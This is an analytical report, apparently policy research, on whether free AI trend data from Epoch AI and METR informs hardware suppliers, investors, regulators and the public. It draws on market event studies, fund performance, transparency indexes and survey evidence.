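| Nvidia Hopper chips, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Largest cloud companies' spending, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | −1% |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | −6% |
| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $559 million | $974 million | −43% |
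| Anthropic's computing commitments, autumn 2026 | over $180 billion | $630 billion | up to −71% |

In most of the errors, outsiders underestimated the boom. Six figures are too few to prove a general bias, and they come from different sources. But at least in these cases, the free information did not overstate demand. Investors got a larger number from Anthropic's own filing than from any of the public tallies.

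The filing also allows a rough check on one paid estimate. Suzuki Shoten's *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era* relays a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from about 38% to more than 70%, which means that serving customers took less than 30 cents of each dollar they paid. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. That is under $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so computing took less than 19 cents of each dollar. Other costs would reduce the margin somewhat. SemiAnalysis was therefore right that the margin had become large, though its estimate would be correct for any margin above 70%.

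These filings have made many outside estimates of Anthropic's past spending and revenue unnecessary. If Anthropic goes public, it will have to publish accounts every quarter. Epoch AI's estimates will matter more for companies that remain private, and for things that accounts leave out, such as how many chips a company uses.

### What Epoch AI's clients pay for

Hardware, energy and investment firms pay Epoch AI for consulting, but they may not lack data. Epoch AI has sold clients summaries of its research on how AI models improve as they grow. A client who buys a summary of free research is paying for explanation or to save time. Other projects, including studies of how much electricity AI will need, did involve new facts. The British research agency ARIA paid Epoch AI to collect data on computing trends and answer its questions in a private report, and Epoch AI then made the data public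 for free.

Epoch AI also chooses some clients because it can learn from them. It worked with the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, to make its estimates of AI's energy use more accurate. The institute paid for Epoch AI's knowledge of AI, but Epoch AI needed the institute's knowledge of electricity just as much.

The questions clients asked would be more useful evidence than a list of clients, which can't show what any of them did differently as a result. A hardware firm that asked how many chips Google had bought lacked a fact that it might have found in the free data, while one that asked whether to build a new factory wanted advice.

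On the other hand, large cloud companies and investors buy SemiAnalysis's models even though Epoch AI's are free, so the free models clearly don't meet all their needs, though they could still influence these buyers. One of SemiAnalysis's engineers told InfoQ that the company also gives away some research, including hands-on tests of more than 100 cloud providers. Presumably it doesn't expect this to make its paid work worthless.

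### Firms without a subscription

The claim that chip analysts already know what the public estimates show is therefore fairly convincing for the large firms that buy paid research. But a small maker of cooling equipment, a regional power company or a newly founded chip designer may not be able to justify paying for that research, and Epoch AI's data could be their only detailed source.

Free data on which data centre projects are actually under construction would help power companies decide how much to build. They know who has asked them for electricity, but may not know who will use the building or how many similar sites the same tenant has planned elsewhere. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. A power company that builds for such a customer could still be paying for the plant long after the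 chips have gone.

Epoch AI's satellite images showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin data centre in January 2025. A supplier who saw this might have delayed an expansion, and one who saw rapid construction elsewhere might have expanded sooner.

If free data does accelerate AI through the hardware industry, it most likely does so through these smaller firms. They gain the most lead time, and a shortage of transformers or cooling units can delay a data centre full of chips. Christiano's overhang argument doesn't ease this concern either, because he thought that gains in computing power were the kind least likely to slow later progress. However, small suppliers have little money and need time to expand their factories. The largest equipment makers could do more to relieve a shortage, but they are already SemiAnalysis customers.

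There is little direct evidence of what smaller suppliers do with the data. The Electric Power Research Institute's work with Epoch AI shows that the electricity industry wanted to know more about AI, but the institute serves the whole industry, so this doesn't show how small power companies use the data. Epoch AI surveys its readers every year about how its research affects them (Epoch AI, 2025). It could ask suppliers and power companies whether they also pay for research, and whether they have changed an order or a building plan because of something they read for free.

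## Whether investors already knew

SemiAnalysis's clients provide a small part of the money behind the AI boom. Pension funds, hedge funds, venture capital firms and private savers also own or fund AI companies, and few of them commission research on cooling towers. Share prices are one way to check what these investors knew. If they already know something, they have traded on it, so its publication should not move the price. If the price jumps when the information comes out, many of them either didn't know it or hadn't acted on it.

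### What a price reaction can show

To run this test, an analyst picks the moment of publication and compares a share's return with what the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return

Beta (β) measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. If a share with a beta of 1.5 falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2.5%.

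The subtraction removes the effect of market-wide news, but not of other news about the same company or industry. If the information leaked, the price may have moved before the analyst starts measuring. If the price doesn't move, investors may have already known the information, thought it irrelevant, or not believed it. Some funds may also have known it for months but had too little money to push the price all the way to the level they thought was right.

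Share prices often move before news is published. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues grouped 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American shares into 1.68 million news events in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026). Counting from five days before publication, abnormal returns in the direction of the news totalled 0.58% by the close on publication day, then fell back to 0.20% over the next 20 trading days. When a rumour came first, shares moved 0.36% on the day of the rumour and only 0.01% on the day of the later report.

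Kargarzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the news caused these moves. Journalists often write about a share because its price has just moved, which makes investors look better informed than they were. When the researchers kept only the first report of each story, the early gain around earnings news fell from 1.41% to 1.02%.

They also found that prices kept drifting for weeks in the direction of news with hard numbers, such as earnings, but tended to reverse after softer stories, such as commentary on the economy. METR's chart is numerical but contains nothing about any company's profits, so it has features of both. A test of its effect on prices should therefore cover the following several weeks as well as the day of publication.

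### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on 16 July 2026. Prices moved immediately after Kimi K3's release, whereas after R1 they moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated.

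| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | no data | −35.1% |

The broad market fell by the same amount both times, but different stocks fell most. Taboga suggests that investors took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to use as other leading models, so it mainly threatened companies selling similar models, such as Zhipu and MiniMax.

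He presents this as an interpretation and warns against treating the figures as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip shares generally while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Other news could have hidden part of a release's effect or exaggerated it, so the falls don't set an upper limit on that effect. He also took the dates from market commentary, so the comparison partly reflects what commentators already believed.

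The fall in the wider market explains little of Nvidia's loss in January 2025. Even if Nvidia's shares moved twice as much as the market (a beta of 2), the market's fall would account for a drop of only 3%. But the main alternative to DeepSeek as an explanation is specific to chips. The newsletter Understanding AI argued at the time that DeepSeek was an unlikely cause, because it had trained its models on Nvidia's chips and because Wall Street had taken a week to react. Later on the day of the fall, President Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan. The writer suspected that someone had tipped off traders, but admitted having no proof. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12% that day, and neither company's shares sold off again after the announcement.

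A reader replied that DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips was the problem, because the chips were older and DeepSeek had needed few of them, and this made Nvidia's newest products look overpriced.

If cheap training did cause the fall in Nvidia's share price, investors took several weeks to react to public information. DeepSeek had published its training cost in December, in the technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. It reported using 2.8 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims about its costs. Even so, it was far below the estimates Taboga cites of $79 million for training GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

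Investors may have missed the report, or not taken the number seriously until R1 showed how good a cheap model could be. Or they may have waited until everybody was talking about DeepSeek, whose app became the most downloaded on the iPhone that weekend. In each case, share prices did not yet reflect an important public fact about the cost of AI, so it's risky to assume that investors already know whatever is in Epoch AI's free data. If traders were reacting to tariffs instead, the episode isn't evidence of whether investors already knew.

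The faster reaction to Kimi K3 might mean that investors had learned from R1 to watch Chinese models more closely. But two cases are too few to establish that, and wide publicity before a release could also speed up the reaction.

### Twenty-nine model releases

Averaging over many releases makes the other news on any one day matter less. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI from April 2024 to March 2026.

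They first had to work out which companies benefit when people use more AI. They took data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, and combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure. For each US-listed company, they estimated how closely its share price had followed that measure over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market. They then calculated the return around each release from buying the 20% of companies with the strongest positive link to AI use and betting against the 20% with the most negative link.

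| Trading days included | Average return | t-statistic | Return after adjustment | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before release to day after | 1.13% | 2.59 | 0.61% | 1.62 |
| Release day and next day | 0.70% | 1.95 | 0.45% | 1.53 |
| Release day to fifth day after | 1.73% | 3.31 | 0.93% | 1.80 |

The adjustment allows for the market and other known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more. None of the adjusted results has a t-statistic that high. The largest adjusted result, 0.93%, has a 95% interval from about −0.1% to 2%. For 36 releases by other developers, the return over the longest period was 0.98% before adjustment and 0.25% after.

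This is moderate evidence that releases give investors new information. But the gap between the two groups of companies began to appear before the release date, so some investors had probably heard or guessed what was coming. The two groups also don't separate AI companies from the rest. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, had the strongest link to AI use in the S&P 500, while the chip designer AMD had one of the most negative. The results therefore don't show whether a release makes investors value the companies that build AI more highly.

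The choice of days matters too. Borri and colleagues count from the day DeepSeek R1 was released, a holiday when American markets were closed. Nvidia's fall on 27 January came four trading days after markets reopened, so only the longest of the three periods includes it.

Government bonds provide another test, because their prices depend on expectations for the whole economy rather than one company's profits. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026; first released in 2025) examined US bonds around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that buyers earn, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

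Andrews and Farboodi then compared the changes in yields with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict when the first general AI system will arrive. Yields fell mainly around model releases when the median prediction moved earlier, and changed much less when it moved later. Bond traders and public forecasters therefore seemed to agree on which models were important. But both groups could have been reacting to the same model, so this doesn't show that the traders were following Metaculus.

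The pattern also depends on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added more models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of downloadable ones, and the average effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases after which the Metaculus prediction rose and those after which it fell. He was also puzzled by the size of the estimates in Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version, which implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%.

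All three studies provide only indirect evidence about trend data. When a company releases a model, investors get a product they can try, a price list and the company's own test results. METR's measurement often comes later, and Epoch AI's chip estimates follow a separate schedule. If both organisations stopped publishing, companies would still release models and investors would still react. The studies weaken the idea that investors know everything about AI in advance, but they don't show that investors learn from public forecasters.

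Share prices around METR's own publication dates would be more direct evidence, but a test using them would detect only large effects. In the study of 29 releases, the adjusted two-day return had a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With a similar number of METR publications and similar noise, the average effect would need to be about 0.6% to be distinguishable from noise. Nvidia was worth roughly $3.5 trillion before its fall in January 2025, so the test might miss an effect that changed its value by about $21 billion.

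A clear price reaction would be easier to interpret, but investors might have overestimated the importance of the result they were reacting to. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, although METR gave Opus a time horizon roughly twice as long. Another looked at the results for each task length and judged that Opus was a month or two ahead of the trend, rather than the four and a half months implied by the headline figure. A fund that bought shares because the time horizon had doubled might have reacted less strongly to a five-point difference in scores.

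### A scenario with no new facts

The test assumes that publication moves prices only by telling investors something new. An essay published in February 2026 casts doubt on that.

Over a weekend late that month, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary memo from June 2028. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the memo describes a disaster in which AI agents have replaced office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. In this scenario, companies spend the wages they save on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. The memo also names companies that suffer, including the food delivery service DoorDash, whose drivers leave for cheap rivals that programmers have built with AI.

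The Dow Jones index fell by 800 points that Monday. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman thought the essay might have played a role, even though it was an opinion piece that "brought no new facts to the table". He compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the economy and the threat of war.

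Investors had other reasons to be nervous that week. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and he had responded with new ones. The European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and many people feared an American attack on Iran. Krugman stressed that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. The companies in the essay could be a better test than the Dow. If DoorDash fell much further than similar companies that the essay didn't mention, tariffs and Iran would be poor explanations, because they should have affected those companies too.

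Not all professional investors took the scenario seriously. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. The firm noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies were using. If demand for computing power drove up its price, people would remain cheaper for some tasks.

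If the essay did cause part of the fall, a price reaction to a METR chart would not prove that the chart's information was new to investors. People can react when something they already know becomes public, for instance because they expect others to sell. The episode also complicates the critics' case, which is mostly about enthusiasm, because a vivid prediction of rapid AI progress may have led people to sell shares.

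### Sequoia's arithmetic

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay for company founders that relied on METR's chart much more directly. It says that general AI has already arrived, in the form of agents that can work on a problem for a long time. It argues that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it's the performance of these agents, and it cites METR for how fast they are improving.

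The essay estimates that agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes" and assumes that this doubles every seven months. Readers can reproduce its first prediction with a short formula:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

An eight-hour working day is 16 times as long as 30 minutes, so agents would need four doublings to reach it, or 28 months at seven months each. Counting from January 2026, they would get there in May 2028, which matches the essay's date of 2028. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in early 2033 (the essay gives 2034) and a century of work in late 2036 (the essay gives 2037).

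The result depends heavily on the starting point and the doubling time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but at a 50% success rate. Sequoia set a higher standard by writing "reliably", and started from a much lower number. It also used METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, although Rein had already called four months a better fit for recent models.

| Length in January 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches eight hours |
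|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 months | May 2028 |
| 30 minutes | 4 months | May 2027 |
| 4 hours 49 minutes, at 50% success | 7 months | June 2026 |
| 4 hours 49 minutes, at 50% success | 4 months | April 2026 |

Several people reviewed drafts of Sequoia's essay, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Sholto Douglas and Ben Mann of Anthropic. Even so, the essay's only figure for the rate of progress came from METR's free chart, and it was the slower of the two rates that METR staff had discussed in public. Sequoia may have wanted to be cautious, and its reviewers may have known better figures they couldn't share. But Sequoia's use of the chart is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading investors have private data that makes it redundant.

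The chart may not have changed Sequoia's investments. The essay says that coding agents such as Claude Code had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks, which its authors could see by using them. They may have formed their view that way and added METR's curve because it made the argument look rigorous. The essay is also partly a sales pitch. It tells founders that "the ambitious version of your roadmap just became the realistic one," and a venture capital firm needs ambitious founders to invest in.

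The chart could have influenced those founders more than Sequoia. Someone deciding in January 2026 whether to start a company would plan differently if agents were going to be able to do a full day's work within about two years. Startups that build products on AI agents pay OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer whenever customers use those products, so encouraging founders with the chart could increase AI companies' revenue even if investors learned nothing from it.

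### From public estimates to a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's career is a clearer example of public data leading to large sums of money. In June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him from his job as a researcher, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. He took Epoch AI's public estimates of how quickly training compute had grown, added an estimate of how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient, and extended both trends. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on these views.

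The fund became enormous. Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio* reports that it peaked at nearly $45 billion. According to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026), it then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. For both figures to be true, it must have more than quintupled in the first half of the year:

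1.885 / 0.35 = 5.39

A person who invested $100 at the start of January had about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 three months later. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left after those three months.

The fund's gains and losses were so large partly because it traded with borrowed money. If a fund holds $3 of shares for every $1 of its own, a 22% fall in those shares costs it about 65% of its money. In July its lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund nearly collapsed. It sold a large part of its listed shares to Citadel.

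Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, cautions that the fund's latest regulatory filing shows only part of what it owns. These filings leave out stakes in private companies, for example, which made up about 30% of the portfolio in the investor letter that BigGo Finance describes. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund had assembled another substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before prices fell again in October. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that Aschenbrenner was considering plans to rebuild the fund and trade with borrowed money again.

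The fund's early success may have been luck, so it doesn't prove that other investors were unaware of the trends in Epoch AI's data. If AI share prices had already reflected those trends, betting on them should not have been so profitable. But borrowed money magnifies the gains from a lucky guess, and the fund's results changed quickly in the third quarter. Many funds also bet on AI, and people mostly hear about the ones with very large gains or losses.

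It is also unclear how much Aschenbrenner needed the public estimates. As a former OpenAI researcher, he probably already had a good sense of how fast training compute was growing, and investors may have trusted him because of his old job. The estimates may have been most useful as evidence he could publish, because he could not share OpenAI's private figures but could cite Epoch AI's, which readers could check. Without them, he might have made the same bets but found it harder to raise money for them.

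### Trading shares and funding companies

Even if public data helped the fund grow, most of its trading gave AI companies no money. When a hedge fund buys Nvidia shares on the stock market, it pays the previous owner. The fund's sale of a large portfolio to Citadel in July likewise gave the companies no cash. This matters for acceleration because a rise in the price of shares that other people own doesn't give AI companies new capital to buy more chips.

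Higher prices do help a company that wants to raise money, because it can sell a smaller part of itself for the same amount:

part sold = new money / (value before the sale + new money)

Suppose an AI company sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. If investors value the company at $100 billion before the sale, it must give them 9.1% of its shares. At $200 billion, it gives them only 4.8%, so its existing owners may decide to raise more. A famous chart could speed up AI by raising valuations, but only if they stayed higher for long enough to affect a share sale.

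Nvidia's experience after DeepSeek shows that a sudden fall in a company's share price can have little effect on spending on AI. Nvidia's shares lost 17% in a few days in January 2025, but its customers kept buying chips. Taboga reports that its revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Cheaper models also encouraged people to use AI more, which required more chips. Revenue might have grown even faster without the fall in the share price, but nobody would have predicted such an increase from that fall.

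For most of the boom, OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares and raised their money through private negotiations. A large investor could ask to see revenue, costs and unreleased models before deciding, and so needed METR's chart much less than an individual buying Nvidia shares did. Traders on cryptocurrency exchanges have also bet on what the two companies would be worth if they listed. Around the release of Kimi K3, these contracts fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but Taboga warns that few people may trade them, which would make their prices unreliable.

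Public data is more likely to matter to the people who supply a large investor's money, such as the trustees of a pension fund. They don't usually meet AI companies or see the companies' private figures, but they decide how much their fund managers may put into AI. A share price or the terms of a funding round wouldn't show whether a free chart had persuaded them, but the presentations their fund managers gave them might, especially if the same managers had asked for less money before METR published its first chart in March 2025.

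## What regulators, journalists and civil society lack, and what they did with public data

A pension fund's managers can ask an AI company for its figures and decline to invest if it refuses. Regulators, journalists and civil society groups have no investment to withhold, so they depend on what the company chooses to publish, what the law requires it to report, and what others can work out.

### What companies keep to themselves

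The closest thing to an official account of this gap is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which was advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose along the way and how the model did in internal tests, but don't disclose much of this. The leading companies also use more capable models internally than they offer the public. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, such as security and trade secrets, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data.

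Bengio and colleagues treat gaps in scientific understanding as a separate problem. Developers can't reliably predict how a new model will behave, so nobody knows some of what regulators most want to know. In September, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove. Publication can't do much to fill these gaps, because companies don't have the answers either.

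Companies have become less willing to disclose the information they do have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated how much 13 AI companies disclose, with a maximum score of 100. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

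The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the training compute of its main model in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. They published more about how their models did in tests, though often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. Public forecasters can fill some of these gaps and not others:

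| What outsiders lack | What public forecasters can add |
|---|---|
| Capabilities of released models | They can test the models themselves |
| Training compute | Rough estimates, but for very few of the newest models |
| Training cost | Estimates based on chips, staff and energy |
| Internal models | Little, unless the company gives them access |
| Training data | Almost nothing |
| Safety problems during development | Little, unless the company gives them access |

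### Models that only staff can see

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why regulators know so little about the models companies use internally. Regulators can learn about a model on sale from customer complaints, researchers' tests and news reports, but they have none of these for a model that only staff use. As a result, they can't reliably find out which internal models exist, what those models can do or what they are doing. By contrast, nuclear inspectors work on site with live data, and drug companies must submit detailed plans before they begin a trial.

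New laws help only a little. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require the same quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before certain duties apply, or gives the state an independent way to check the summaries. A bill in the US Congress would let officials demand code, data and the models themselves, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because officials need information to start the oversight that would provide it.

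Public data could help officials with the first step, which is working out which companies to ask for information. Epoch AI's database of data centres shows roughly who has enough chips to train a leading model. That would be more useful in California, which has no register of the companies its law covers, than in New York, which has one.

Officials need companies to provide the rest of the information. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose how long internal models work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest that companies report how internal models score on a few public benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by the public forecaster METR.

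Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. The researchers suggest publishing only a summary, delaying the release of details, or giving the details to regulators in confidence.

A confidential report gives the regulator information without also giving it to rivals and investors. Publication is therefore a poor way to inform a regulator of the facts most likely to speed up a race. But if those facts are reported only in confidence, journalists and campaigners can't see them or check whether the regulator is doing its job.

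### The missing compute figures

Public forecasters used to estimate training compute fairly well, but they are losing the ability to do so. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, published by the website Our World in Data, charts notable AI models since 1950. Most of the chart's figures are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that half the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Companies have not reported training compute for any of the leading models on her timeline.

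Bachler wants these figures because AI improves in two ways. Companies use more computing power, and researchers find methods that get more out of it:

total improvement = growth in compute × growth in efficiency

Suppose, with invented numbers, that last year's methods would have needed 300 times the compute of last year's best model to match a new model. If the new model used an estimated 10 times as much compute, better methods account for the other factor of 30. But if that estimate is too low by a factor of 30, compute accounts for the whole improvement. A government could then expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow AI down, whereas progress from better methods could continue even if nobody built another data centre.

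AI companies could settle this quickly. Ritchie says that they must already track their compute for regulatory reporting, and that a handful of regulators can see the numbers. One of her readers objected that companies would count operations differently, so they would need a common definition first.

If Ritchie is right, those few regulators learn less from Epoch AI's estimates than other outsiders do. The two articles are also an example of civil society using public data, since their writers used Epoch AI's dataset, and especially its gaps, to demand that companies publish the real figures. Both articles came out on 7 December 2026, so companies have had little time to respond.

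### Measurements or expectations

Knowing more about current AI models might not change what people expect of future ones. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to the American public and to its own staff. Of the staff who answered, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). But the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

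Anthropic surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, so chance could move these percentages by only a point or two. Staff who are excited about AI may have been more likely to respond, but that could hardly explain a 52-point gap.

The same division appeared in what people expected for their own jobs. On average, American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

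These results suggest that many outsiders differ from insiders more in where they expect AI to go than in what they know about current AI. If so, outsiders learn more from the slope of METR's chart than from its latest point, and they may learn even more from a forecast.

But the public's agreement with Anthropic's staff may be shallow. Someone can correctly say that AI writes computer programs without knowing whether it can work on one for ten minutes or for a week. The difference matters little in an opinion poll but a great deal to an official writing a rule about AI agents.

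The staff's expectations also aren't necessarily more accurate than the public's. Anthropic's staff had private information, because they had seen unreleased models, but they work for a company that needs investors to believe in rapid progress. Outside experts have been less sure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The previous survey, a year earlier, had put it at 2060. When experts change their minds that quickly, it's hard to say what a well-informed member of the public should believe.

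To see what the disagreement would mean for the economy, Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into an economic model. PyTorchKR reports that the model's median prediction for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% using the public's answers and 17.1% using those of Anthropic's staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this difference. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

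METR's experiments on programmers' productivity are more relevant to that disagreement than its time horizons, which can't resolve it because they don't measure how much time people save. The first experiment found that programmers were bad at judging their own time savings, so both the public and Anthropic's staff may be wrong about how much AI helps them.

### Would a forecast change anyone's mind?

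Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in each. A forecast that convinced the public of faster progress might therefore make people more worried about jobs. But the link is only a correlation, and people who are already anxious about work may be quicker to believe that AI will take it over.

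Comparing AI experts with the public doesn't support the idea that informed people naturally demand tighter rules. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Among Americans, 64% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Yet the experts forecast much faster adoption of AI than the public does. Many of them chose to work in AI because they liked it, so their optimism may not come from knowing more.

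A survey experiment is a better test, because researchers decide at random who sees the information. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three such experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than catastrophic risks throughout.

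Their experiments tested headlines, so they show that a short text can change how concerned people are, but they don't show whether METR's or Epoch AI's forecasts and charts do. Someone could cheaply run the same kind of test on trend data. If Anthropic had shown METR's chart to a random half of the 10,980 adults it surveyed before asking them about 2030, it could have reliably detected a change of about three percentage points in the 39% figure. It would be harder to recruit enough legislators or officials, whose views matter more for policy.

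### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws now use training compute to decide which AI models they cover, and people often cite this as proof that public data shapes regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 adopted the same threshold later that year.

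Lawmakers used training compute in these rules, a quantity that Epoch AI publishes and had been tracking since before any of the rules existed. That doesn't show where lawmakers got their numbers, and none of the three texts credits Epoch AI or any other public forecaster.

There is some circumstantial evidence that public data influenced the European threshold. When the EU was negotiating its law in 2023, the best-known model was GPT-4, and OpenAI had refused to publish its training compute. Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold the EU chose. Anyone who wanted a threshold that covered GPT-4 needed either an outside estimate or private information from OpenAI. A company subject to the rule would have had a reason to suggest a higher number, so an independent estimate would have been valuable. But officials could have used someone else's estimate or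 picked a round number.

California lawmakers may have copied an earlier law. A previous state bill, SB 1047, had also used 10^26 before the governor vetoed it in 2024. He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of AI policy. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and that the state should be able to change both the number and what it measures. They did not argue for or against any bill. SB 53 became law three months later with the number from 2023.

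Public estimates could do more to show whether a threshold still works, but their errors are a serious problem. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, the true figure is between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^27, so the model might be below the European threshold or far above the Californian one.

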